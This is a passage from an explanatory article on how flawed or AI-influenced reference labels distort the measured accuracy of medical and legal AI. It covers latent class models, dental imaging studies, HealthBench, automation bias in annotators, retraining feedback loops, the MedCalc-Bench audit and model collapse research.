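
A latent class model tries to do without a better test altogether. It treats each patient's true condition as hidden ("latent") and looks for the prevalence and error rates that best explain the pattern of answers. For two conditionally independent tests, the probability that both are positive is:

P(+,+) = P × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

The other three combinations of answers have similar equations. Two tests on one group of patients produce four counts, but only three are free to vary because the four must add up to the total. Three counts can't determine five unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities), so infinitely many solutions fit the data.

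Hui and Walter's 1980 solution was to give both tests to two groups with different prevalence. The second group doubles the free counts to six but adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, which brings the number of unknowns to six as well. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which uses the method, lists its requirements: the prevalence must differ between the groups, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must be conditionally independent. Giving three tests to a single group also works if the tests are conditionally independent, because there are then seven free counts and seven unknowns. Menten and Lesaffre (2015) give the equation for any number of tests in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*.

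These models infer accuracy from agreement, so shared errors can badly distort their estimates. In a variant of the 1,000-patient example, only 60 of the 100 tumours are visible on the film. Two radiologists and an AI each flag 90% of the patients with visible tumours and 5% of everyone else, including the 40 patients with hidden tumours. A latent class model will fit these answers perfectly with a prevalence of 6%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The true prevalence is 10% and the true sensitivity is 56%. The model has correctly separated the patients whose films look like cancer from those whose films don't, but a developer who took the first group to be everyone with cancer would miss the 40 patients with hidden tumours.

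Statisticians can add terms for correlated errors, but each term is another unknown to estimate. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 people taking five tests. Four worked in a similar way, and the fifth, modelled on a laboratory culture, had errors independent of the other four. Models that wrongly assumed independence between all the tests gave biased results, so Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for correlation even when researchers are unsure whether it exists. When an AI and several radiologists read the same film, they have no independent test like the fifth unless someone adds an outcome label such as a biopsy. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well but give very different accuracy figures, and it recommends reporting results from a range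 of models.

### Dental X-rays

Dentistry has some of the clearest evidence on how often AI developers take their labels from people reading the same image the AI receives. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the labels came from people reading the same image. Eight used something independent of the image, usually a cone-beam CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray). Two used a mixture, and the source could not be determined in one.

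Much of the disease does not show on an ordinary dental X-ray. In a study of 67 teeth from human cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray detected 27% of the cases confirmed in the tissue, compared with 89% for cone-beam CT. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate how much disease an AI would detect if it simply reproduced such readings. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% measured against the readings, it would detect 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 26%, of the true cases.

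They present this as a scenario, since an AI might also pick up signs that readers overlook. The measured figure is too low if the AI's errors are independent of the readers' errors, as it was for the perfect AI, and too high if the AI imitates the readers. A study that uses only readings of the same image cannot show which is the case. Keeping the AI's answers from the readers would not help, because both would still miss whatever the image does not show.

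One family of commercial dental software has been tested against both human readings of X-rays and a separate reference, cone-beam CT. In a study of 20 X-rays, its sensitivity was 92.3% measured against two people's readings of the same images. In a different study of 334 X-rays, its sensitivity was 47.9% and clinicians' was 65.3%, measured against CT scans read by specialists who had not seen the software's answers. The studies differed in size and patients, so the reference standard may not explain the whole gap. But a hospital that had seen only the first figure would have had no reason to suspect that the software was worse than its own dentists.

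The 77% describes the studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary found and may not hold for dental AI in general. They classified the studies with help from Anthropic's Claude and checked each classification against the original text, but no second person repeated the work independently.

### Physicians as graders

Professionals can also judge answers instead of supplying them, as in OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria for scoring the replies. The criteria describe what a good reply should include or avoid. A physician's reply can score lower than an AI's on criteria that other physicians wrote, whereas a radiologist scored against her own labels always gets 100%.

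OpenAI also asked physicians to improve on its models' replies. They raised the scores of replies from September 2024 models, but not of replies from April 2025 models. Physicians working without AI scored lowest. On this benchmark, physicians' revisions stopped measurably improving the replies within about seven months. Doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the result is weaker evidence about their medical knowledge than about their skill at this kind of writing.

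Its successor, *HealthBench Professional*, covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 outside it. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI deliberately included more of the conversations that were hard for its models, and about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses. Both choices should have narrowed the models' lead over the physicians.

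Criteria written by several physicians are a better standard than one physician's reply, for much the same reason that a panel is better than a single reader. But a reply earns nothing for a correct point that none of the physicians thought of, and it may gain points for repeating an outdated belief they all share. HealthBench can show that an AI satisfies physicians' criteria better than physicians do, but it becomes less informative as the AI's knowledge goes beyond what physicians would think to ask for.

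The grading has a similar limit. GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, decides whether each reply in HealthBench meets each criterion. OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, scoring 0.709 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 replies and got 0.707. Neither figure shows whether GPT-4.1 or the physicians were right when they disagreed.

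In the Harvard study of emergency patients, physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI. Blinding kept them from favouring their colleagues or marking down a machine, but it could not correct a mistaken belief they shared with the doctors they were grading. To recognize a better diagnosis than they would have made, graders need information that the doctors and the AI lacked, such as what happened to the patient afterwards.

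### Relevance in litigation

Lawyers have less to check their labels against. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and other files for those relevant to the case, and two reviewers often disagree about the same document. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, a lawyer and a computer scientist, examined such disagreements and concluded that most were plain mistakes and only a minority reflected real differences of opinion. If so, relevance usually has a right answer that a more careful reviewer could find. Where reviewers really do differ in opinion, asking a second lawyer only adds another opinion.

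In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared software-assisted review with human review, using data from a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. On average across five searches, the software-assisted reviews found 77% of the relevant documents, and the human reviewers found 59%. Of the documents marked as relevant, 85% were correct in the software-assisted reviews, compared with 32% in the human reviews.

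Reviewers supplied the ground truth, and the competing teams could appeal the reviewers' decisions to a senior lawyer, which is a form of discrepancy analysis. A team had no reason to appeal when its software and the reviewer had made the same mistake, so those errors stayed in the labels, and the figures probably overstate the software's accuracy somewhat. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the gap in the second pair of numbers is too wide.

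Older review software learns from documents that lawyers have marked, so it can pick up their habits, as an image-reading AI does. A language model can instead work from a written description of what counts as relevant. Its errors may therefore overlap less with the reviewers' errors, which would make their labels more useful for ranking it. Measuring its accuracy would still be difficult, particularly where only 1 document in 100 is relevant. At that prevalence, a perfect system would score 14% against the labels of a single reviewer as accurate as the radiologist in the earlier example.

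## Labels influenced by AI, and retraining on them

Scoring an AI against the labels of a radiologist who reads films alone may underrate the AI if it is more accurate than she is, but her labels are at least independent of it. If she sees the AI's answer first, it influences her label. If the AI's next version is then trained on labels from the hospital's records, it will be trained on some of the AI's mistakes as if they were correct.

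### One label through the loop

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a tumour half hidden behind the heart, and an AI gives "no cancer" a probability of 80%. The radiologist sees that answer, looks at the X-ray for a few seconds and clicks "accept". The hospital's database stores "no cancer" with her name and the time. It would store the same entry if she had studied the X-ray for five minutes and reached that conclusion herself.

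Later the developer uses the records to update the model, as is normal for clinical models. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives the example of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, which updates its prostate cancer prediction models every year. If this film goes into the training set, training raises the model's 80% slightly, whereas a corrected label would have lowered it. If the film goes into the test set, a new version is marked correct if it misses the tumour.

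How much damage this does depends on how often people accept wrong suggestions.

### What happens when annotators see suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in an experiment with 410 paid online workers. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses in advance. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and tagged each with whichever of 20 themes applied. Five people read each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw tags from GPT-4: one as a plain list, one as a list with a note that it came from AI, and one as highlighted options on the form.

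The control group's majority chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw the suggestions. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw the suggestions were also more confident in their answers.

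Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 tags against each set of labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that are correct with the share of correct tags it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. For one tag, about health education and support, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from Meta's Llama model, Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

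The suggestions would also have changed what a researcher learned from the conversations. The control group found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. The task is subjective, unassisted workers often disagreed with each other, and GPT-4 may have noticed themes that they overlooked. But 0.79 mostly measures how readily people accept GPT-4's tags, so it can't establish whether the tags were right. The workers were not experts, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist the suggestions better.

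*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment using a task with right answers. In it, 2,784 people checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Requiring some participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made them more likely to accept wrong ones. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than people who favoured automation.

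The result on effort matters for hospitals because software that requires a radiologist to justify overruling the AI, but lets her agree with one click, adds to the legal incentive she already has to agree. Making disagreement as easy as agreement would be a cheap improvement, though it would not make her judgment independent.

AI suggestions do not always make people's opinions converge. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 people marked when events began and ended in ambiguous video clips and labeled the events, for example as normal or abnormal. Each person did five clips with AI suggestions and five without. Suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made people more consistent with each other overall, but the variety of labels hardly changed. The suggestions seem to have helped mainly with placing the start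 and end of each event, which is mechanical work. That may be why they saved time here but not in the tagging experiment. This was a small pilot, and Gutiérrez and colleagues caution that it does not rule out subtler influence on the labels.

### Radiologists who see a wrong answer

Automation bias affects experts too. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) announced an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the details. The 27 radiologists first read 10 mammograms with correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the system. They then read 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the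 time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for those with moderate experience, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

The AI in that experiment was fictitious, and the researchers chose its errors, so the figures do not predict how often radiologists follow a real product. A more recent study compared reading with and without AI and tracked the readers' eyes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the test set had 60 mammograms, and that the AI gave false negatives on 14 and false positives on another 14.

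At those rates, if an AI missed 100 cancers, radiologists reading alone would mislabel 29 of them "no cancer", and radiologists who saw the AI's answer would mislabel 61. The additional errors are on films the AI got wrong, where the developer needs a correct label. But AI errors were far more common in the test set than they should be in a clinic, and radiologists may behave differently in a clinic.

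The effect was much smaller in a radiography experiment that asked participants for their own diagnosis first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, seeing the AI's answer afterwards raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). Committing to an answer first may have limited the AI's influence, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

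A hospital might welcome AI-influenced labels even though they hide some of the AI's mistakes. The feedback raises accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 4.8 points when the AI is wrong, so it improves accuracy on average as long as the AI is right more than about 26% of the time.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

A hospital could monitor its AI by counting how often radiologists overrule it. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of films, radiologists reading alone are wrong on 12%, and their errors are independent. If the radiologists read every film without seeing the AI's answer, the hospital would see 158 disagreements per 1,000 films. Only the AI would be wrong in 44 of these, and only the radiologist in the other 114.

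Now suppose they accept 80% of the AI's answers unchecked and read the other 20% as carefully as before. The hospital sees only a fifth of the disagreements, about 32, or 3.2% of all cases. Then the hospital replaces its scanner, and the AI's error rate rises to 20%.

| Per 1,000 films | AI wrong on 5% | AI wrong on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 50 | 200 |
| Disagreements if radiologists read every film independently | 158 | 272 |
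| Disagreements the hospital sees if they accept 80% unchecked | 32 | 54 |
| Wrong labels in the records | 64 | 184 |

The AI makes four times as many errors, but visible disagreement rises only from 3.2% to 5.4%. A developer who scored the AI against the records would report that its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 94.6%, when it actually fell from 95% to 80%. If the radiologists had also come to trust the AI more and accepted 90% of its answers unchecked, visible disagreement would have fallen to 2.7%, and the AI would have appeared to improve.

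The hospital could correct for this if it knew what share of the AI's answers the radiologists had accepted unchecked. Dividing the visible 5.4% by the 20% they actually read gives the true disagreement of 27.2%. The AI's error rate is then (d − r)/(1 − 2r), where d is the true disagreement and r is the radiologists' error rate, here (0.272 − 0.12)/0.76, or 20%. But the database does not record whether a radiologist read a case carefully or accepted the AI's answer unchecked, and r is also unknown unless someone has tested the radiologists without AI.

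Adding reviewers helps little if they all see the same AI suggestion. Suppose 90% of stored labels are right, and a reviewer approves 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. After three independent approvals, a label has a 99.7% chance of being right. If the AI's suggestion leads reviewers to approve 95% of the wrong ones too, that chance stays at 90% after three approvals. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that quality-control methods that assume independent reviewers can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label when the reviewers share a bias. They also identify conditions in which asking someone for a new label resolves the doubt but further approvals of the old one cannot.

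### How retraining can pull a better AI back

In the first column of the table, the AI is wrong on 5% of films, but 6.4% of the labels in the records are wrong. Suppose its makers trained it originally on biopsy results, which is how it came to outperform the radiologists, and now retrain it on these records. If the new version reproduces its labels, mistakes included, its error rate will be:

e_next = a × e + (1 − a) × r

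Here e is the current AI's error rate, a is the share of its answers that radiologists accept unchecked, and r is the radiologists' own error rate. With a = 0.8 and r = 12%, the AI's error rate rises from 5% to 6.4% after one round of retraining, then to 7.5% and 8.4% after the next two. After ten rounds it is 11.2%. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the AI and the radiologists.

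Under the same rule, an AI that starts out worse than the radiologists improves. An error rate of 20% would fall to 18.4% after one round and keep falling towards 12%. If radiologists accepted every AI label, the error rate would not change. If they read every film independently, it would reach 12% in one round. So as long as the AI copies the mistakes in its labels, more careful checking makes an AI that is better than the radiologists get worse faster.

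That last condition is often too pessimistic, because training averages out occasional mistakes. Suppose all of the AI's errors involve one recognizable kind of shadow, and radiologists who check a film with that shadow are right 88% of the time. If they accept 80% of the AI's answers unchecked, 82.4% of the labels for that shadow are wrong, and a model that learns the majority answer will keep making the error. On other films only 2.4% of labels are wrong, and training averages those out. The AI's error rate then stays at 5% instead of rising towards 12%. If radiologists accepted fewer than about 43% of answers unchecked, most labels for the shadow would be right, and the next version would stop making the error.

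Averaging radiologists' labels doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share. Suppose the AI recognizes a type of tumour that 70% of radiologists miss. If they accept 80% of its answers unchecked and label the rest themselves, only 14% of the labels for that tumour are wrong, and the AI keeps its skill after retraining. If they accept only 20% unchecked, the share of wrong labels rises to 56%, and retraining removes the skill.

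If the AI simply copies its labels, its error rate always stays between its starting point and the radiologists' own. It can go higher if each new version also adds mistakes of its own, for instance because it learned from too few examples. If n is the error this adds per round, the rule becomes:

e_next = a × e + (1 − a) × r + n

The error rate then settles at r + n/(1 − a). If each version adds one percentage point, it settles at 17% when radiologists accept 80% of answers unchecked and at 32% when they accept 95%. If they accept everything, nobody removes old mistakes, and the error rate keeps rising.

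### Simulations on hospital records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated such a loop using data from about 31,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. Their models predicted which patients would die. In their scenario, doctors who believe a false prediction of death stop trying to cure the patient, who then dies, so the prediction changes the outcome. The simulation therefore changes a wrongly flagged patient's label from "survived" to "died" before the next model update. A diagnostic label would change in the same way if a doctor copied the AI's false alarm into the record.

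The models started with a false positive rate of 20%, which kept climbing over successive updates when the simulated doctors trusted them completely. In one run of 50 updates, the rate rose while the AUC, a popular measure of performance, stayed stable. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, and the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. But the alarm threshold had changed. After each update, the researchers reset it to produce a 20% false positive rate on the data so far. Those data now counted many false alarms as real deaths, so the true rate was higher.

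The usual advice to keep a model current also failed under the feedback loop. With clean labels, a model updated every year did much better than one left as it was in 1997, but with the loop, the old model did better.

False positives rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only 50% to 90% of the time. Training on all the data, including the original clean records, worked better than training on the latest year alone. The most effective remedy was to discard every new case that the model had flagged. This removed the corrupted labels, but also the true positives that a new version could have learned from. Adam and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's sensitivity seems to jump after deployment, which may mean that its predictions have started to influence the labels.

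A second set of simulations looked at what a developer can control. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), the same researchers mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a label. They found that:

- A lower false positive rate at the start slowed the deterioration. At a starting rate of 20%, larger neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they could fit the false labels more closely. At 10%, the size of the model made no clear difference.
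- Standard techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely helped substantially.
- Frequent updates did little extra harm if the developer kept all the old data. They did much more harm if the developer discarded old data, because corrupted labels then made up a larger share of what remained.

A model with a 20% false positive rate, half of whose errors reached the labels, deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate, all of whose errors did. Both began with about the same number of corrupted labels. But raising the threshold to lower the rate from 20% to 10% removes only borderline errors, while correcting half of all the errors at random also removes some that the model made with high confidence. This is another reason for a hospital to give its radiologists a random sample of cases instead of only those on which the AI is unsure.

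Software for finding mislabelled cases was not a good substitute for such corrections. The methods the researchers tried did reasonably well on one dataset when the errors were random. Errors from the feedback loop were harder to find, and on a credit risk dataset no method did better than chance. This makes sense because the false labels agree with what the model already predicts. Adam and colleagues recommend recording a doctor's opinion both before and after the prediction for a random fraction of patients, which is close to using a holdout set. A silent trial, in which a model runs in a hospital but nobody sees its output, cannot reveal the problem because the model cannot influence anyone.

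The harm in real deployments may be much milder than in these worst cases. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned doctors at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often the system changed what happened, then simulated retraining with a range of such rates. For CHARTwatch, the loss in AUC was less than 2% at any one retraining, but the losses added up over time. A hospital that finds little change after one retraining could wrongly expect the same after ten.

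Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, treat the cycle of training, prediction and new data as one repeated process. They derive conditions under which the gaps between a model's predictions and its data shrink to zero, stay level or spread without limit. A model whose gaps shrink to zero may still be inaccurate, because the data by then include its earlier predictions, and it can match them perfectly by reproducing its own output.

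### The MedCalc-Bench audit

Sometimes AI writes the labels from the beginning. MedCalc-Bench is a public test of whether language models can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as one that estimates the risk of bleeding. It has about 11,000 cases covering 55 scores. To produce the labels, an older model, GPT-3.5, matched patients with suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and ordinary code did the arithmetic.

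Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 test cases. They first had five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check each label and its derivation, and at least four of the five found a likely error in 26.6% of cases. They then had Gemini recompute the scores without seeing the original labels, and it produced a consistent answer for 887 cases. In 220 of these the answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 Gemini judged the score impossible to compute from the notes. Together these make up 27.3% of the test cases.

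Some of the errors are obvious. In one case, GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a physiologically impossible value. In another, the code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one item twice. A third label included a correction for high blood sugar even though the patient's blood sugar was low.

Three physicians then worked out the scores for 50 cases where the two sets of labels differed most, generally without seeing either set. The original labels agreed with the physicians in 10 cases (20%) and the recomputed ones in 37 (74%). These percentages don't describe the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose cases with large disagreements. Only one physician reviewed each case, so some of the physicians' answers may also be wrong.

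The faulty labels made newer AI look worse than it was. Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. Part of that gain could be spurious, because the physicians checked only disputed cases. Most of the corrected labels are therefore Gemini's, and a model that misreads a scoring rule the same way Gemini does gets credit for the mistake. Discrepancy analysis has the same weakness. Checking only disputed cases also means that the 27% omits errors GPT-4 and Gemini share.

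The effect on training is clearer, because Ye and colleagues could measure it against the physicians' answers. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 cases with a reward for matching the label. One copy had the original labels and the other had the recomputed ones. On the 50 cases the physicians had scored, accuracy rose from 28% to 38.4% with the original labels and from 28% to 51.9% with the recomputed ones.

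| Labels used in training | Agreement of the labels with physicians | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with facts extracted by GPT-4 | 20% | 38.4% |
| Recomputed by Gemini | 74% | 51.9% |

So the model still learned something from the faulty labels, but much less than from the better ones. The 13.5-point gap is large partly because it was measured on the most disputed cases. The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 cases with recomputed labels, and about one point on related medical tests.

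The better labels in this experiment also came from an AI, so a label is not bad just because an AI produced it. Gemini was a stronger model than GPT-4, could look up the scoring rules, and worked without seeing the original answers. But to show that Gemini's labels were better, the researchers needed the physicians, who could do this because they can still compute these scores without AI.

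## Model collapse and how far it applies to professional records

The MedCalc-Bench experiment involved only one round of training an AI on another AI's labels. If developers train each new model on the output of the one before, errors can build up over the generations, which researchers call model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) divides it into two stages. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in the original data. Later, its output has little variety and barely resembles that data. The early stage is a realistic risk for hospital records, but the late stage requires conditions that few hospitals would create.

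### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a condition affects 1 patient in 1,000, and a developer trains a model on reports about 1,000 patients. On average the sample contains one case, but the chance that it contains none is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If it contains none, a model that reproduced the sample's frequencies exactly would never write a report that mentions the condition. A second model trained on the first one's reports could not learn about the condition, and neither could any later one.

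Even if the first sample contains a case, the condition has a similar chance of vanishing in the next round. When each model writes 1,000 reports for its successor, the chance that the condition has vanished is 53% after the second sample and 69% after the fourth. A condition ten times as common has only about a 2% chance of vanishing by the fourth sample. A model can therefore lose many rare conditions while its reports still look normal.

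Shumailov and colleagues consider this sampling error the main cause of collapse. They also note that a model may be too simple to represent the data and that the training method may introduce errors. Both problems can worsen the collapse by adding output that never occurred in the real data.

Measurements lose variety in a similar way. Suppose a laboratory measures 100 patients, fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the results, draws 100 artificial values from that curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on. With the standard formula, the variance is right on average in every round. But each round multiplies the previous variance by a random factor, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves only 99% of it. In a typical run, the variance after t rounds with samples of size n is approximately:

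variance after t rounds = original variance × e^(−t/(n − 1))

With 100 values per round, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance tends to zero with probability 1. The average variance over many runs stays level only because a few runs develop very large variance. A developer gets only one run, so *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by the probability that a single run goes wrong rather than by average error.

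Larger samples slow this down a lot. With 10,000 values per round, a typical run still has 99% of its variance after 100 rounds. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the more alarming predictions, points out that the expected number of rounds before only one kind of output remains is proportional to D × H. D is the number of examples in each round, and H is the entropy of the original data, a measure of their variety. Under this simple theory, a model trained on most of the public internet would take trillions of rounds to reach that point. A hospital has far fewer records, and rare conditions vanish long before everything else does. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose rare data, though they say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

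### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They trained it on a standard collection of text, then trained each new version on text the previous version had generated. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The first version scored 34 on real text, and later versions scored 20 to 28 points worse. When they included a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

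Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept all of the earlier data. They trained small language models on children's stories, and each model then wrote as much text as the original collection contained. Error rose from round to round when the new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when they added it to all the earlier text. Keeping the data helped less with a model that generated faces, whose error still rose slowly and which stopped producing details such as glasses.

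They also analysed a simple linear model in which the inputs stay real and only the labels change. In each round, the latest model relabels the same inputs, with some random noise. This is fairly close to a hospital that keeps its patients' scans but lets an AI label them. If E is the error of the first model, trained on real labels, the error of the nth model is:

- E × n if the new labels replace the old ones
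- E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the developer keeps all of them

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By the tenth model, the error is 10 times E with replacement but only 1.55 times E with accumulation. With accumulation, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the training data than the last, so its noise adds less error.

This guarantee holds only if the noise is random and independent from round to round. An AI that misses the same kind of tumour every year adds the same mistake to every batch, so accumulating the batches does not average it out.

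Some of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 publications. In one earlier experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called the increase collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

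*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a result known as strong model collapse, in which even 0.1% of synthetic data in a training set can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which is about whether a model gets worse without limit, not whether more data makes it better. A hospital's AI could have a stable error rate, as they predict, and still gain nothing from another million records of the same mixed quality.

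*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. This is true of a closed loop, but a model can learn from another model's output without collapsing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on each other's data. In its theory, a model collapses only if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can therefore remain stable if the model that produced the data keeps learning from real cases. So a developer who uses an old AI once to label images from a new scanner takes a much smaller risk than one who has each AI label the training data for the next.

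### Four generations of medical AI

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed medical test of model collapse in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They first trained models on real medical data. For each later generation, they started again from the same general-purpose model and trained it only on the previous generation's output, so any decline came from the data and not from training one model for too long.

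They repeated this with several kinds of data:

- 216,307 chest X-ray reports, 790 clinical notes from several specialties, and discharge instructions for hospital patients, all with versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019
- 1,000 records of glaucoma patients, with the newer and larger Qwen3-8B
- 9,781 chest X-rays with their reports, with R2GenGPT, a model that writes a report from an image
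- 5,534 chest X-rays without reports, with a model that generates images

For the 790 clinical notes, the decline looked like this:

| | Different words | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| Synthetic, generation 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| Synthetic, generation 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
| Synthetic, generation 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
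| Synthetic, generation 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

In the first generation, the notes lost only 4% of their distinct words but 29% of their distinct medical terms. Someone who checked only the overall vocabulary would have missed most of the early damage. The vocabulary of the glaucoma records grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, but much of the new material was irrelevant, and the terms for distinguishing types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

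The R2GenGPT experiment is the closest to radiology. Every generation of the model trained on the same real X-rays, but only the first learned from reports by radiologists. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% at the start to 0.9% by the fourth generation of synthetic training, when all the reports together used only 94 different words. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" for X-rays with a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. He and colleagues used keyword matching to identify findings in the reports, so the exact rates are uncertain. They also give conflicting figures for how often the model detected a collapsed lung and for an overall safety score, which makes those two results unusable.

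In another experiment, two physicians edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. Each of four model generations had written one summary for each of 25 patients, and the physicians did not know which generation had written which. They changed 57% of the text from the first model, which was trained on real summaries, 65% from the next generation, and an average of 88% from the last two. A current model would probably have needed much less editing in the first generation, given how high the 57% figure is. A doctor with a full ward might also have signed some of these summaries with fewer changes.

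### Three attempts to prevent the decline

He and colleagues tried three remedies with GPT-2 and sets of 5,000 X-ray reports. The first was to mix in real reports in every round. The second was to generate more synthetic reports, up to 25,000 by the last round. The third was to keep the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and the real reports that were most unusual, to remove bad synthetic text and retain rare cases. They used this filter with a mixture of 25% real and 75% synthetic reports.

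| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 |
| 10,000 rising to 25,000 synthetic reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

The model trained on real reports alone scored about 5.4. On this measure, most of the benefit came from the first 25% of real data, and more synthetic data worsened the score.

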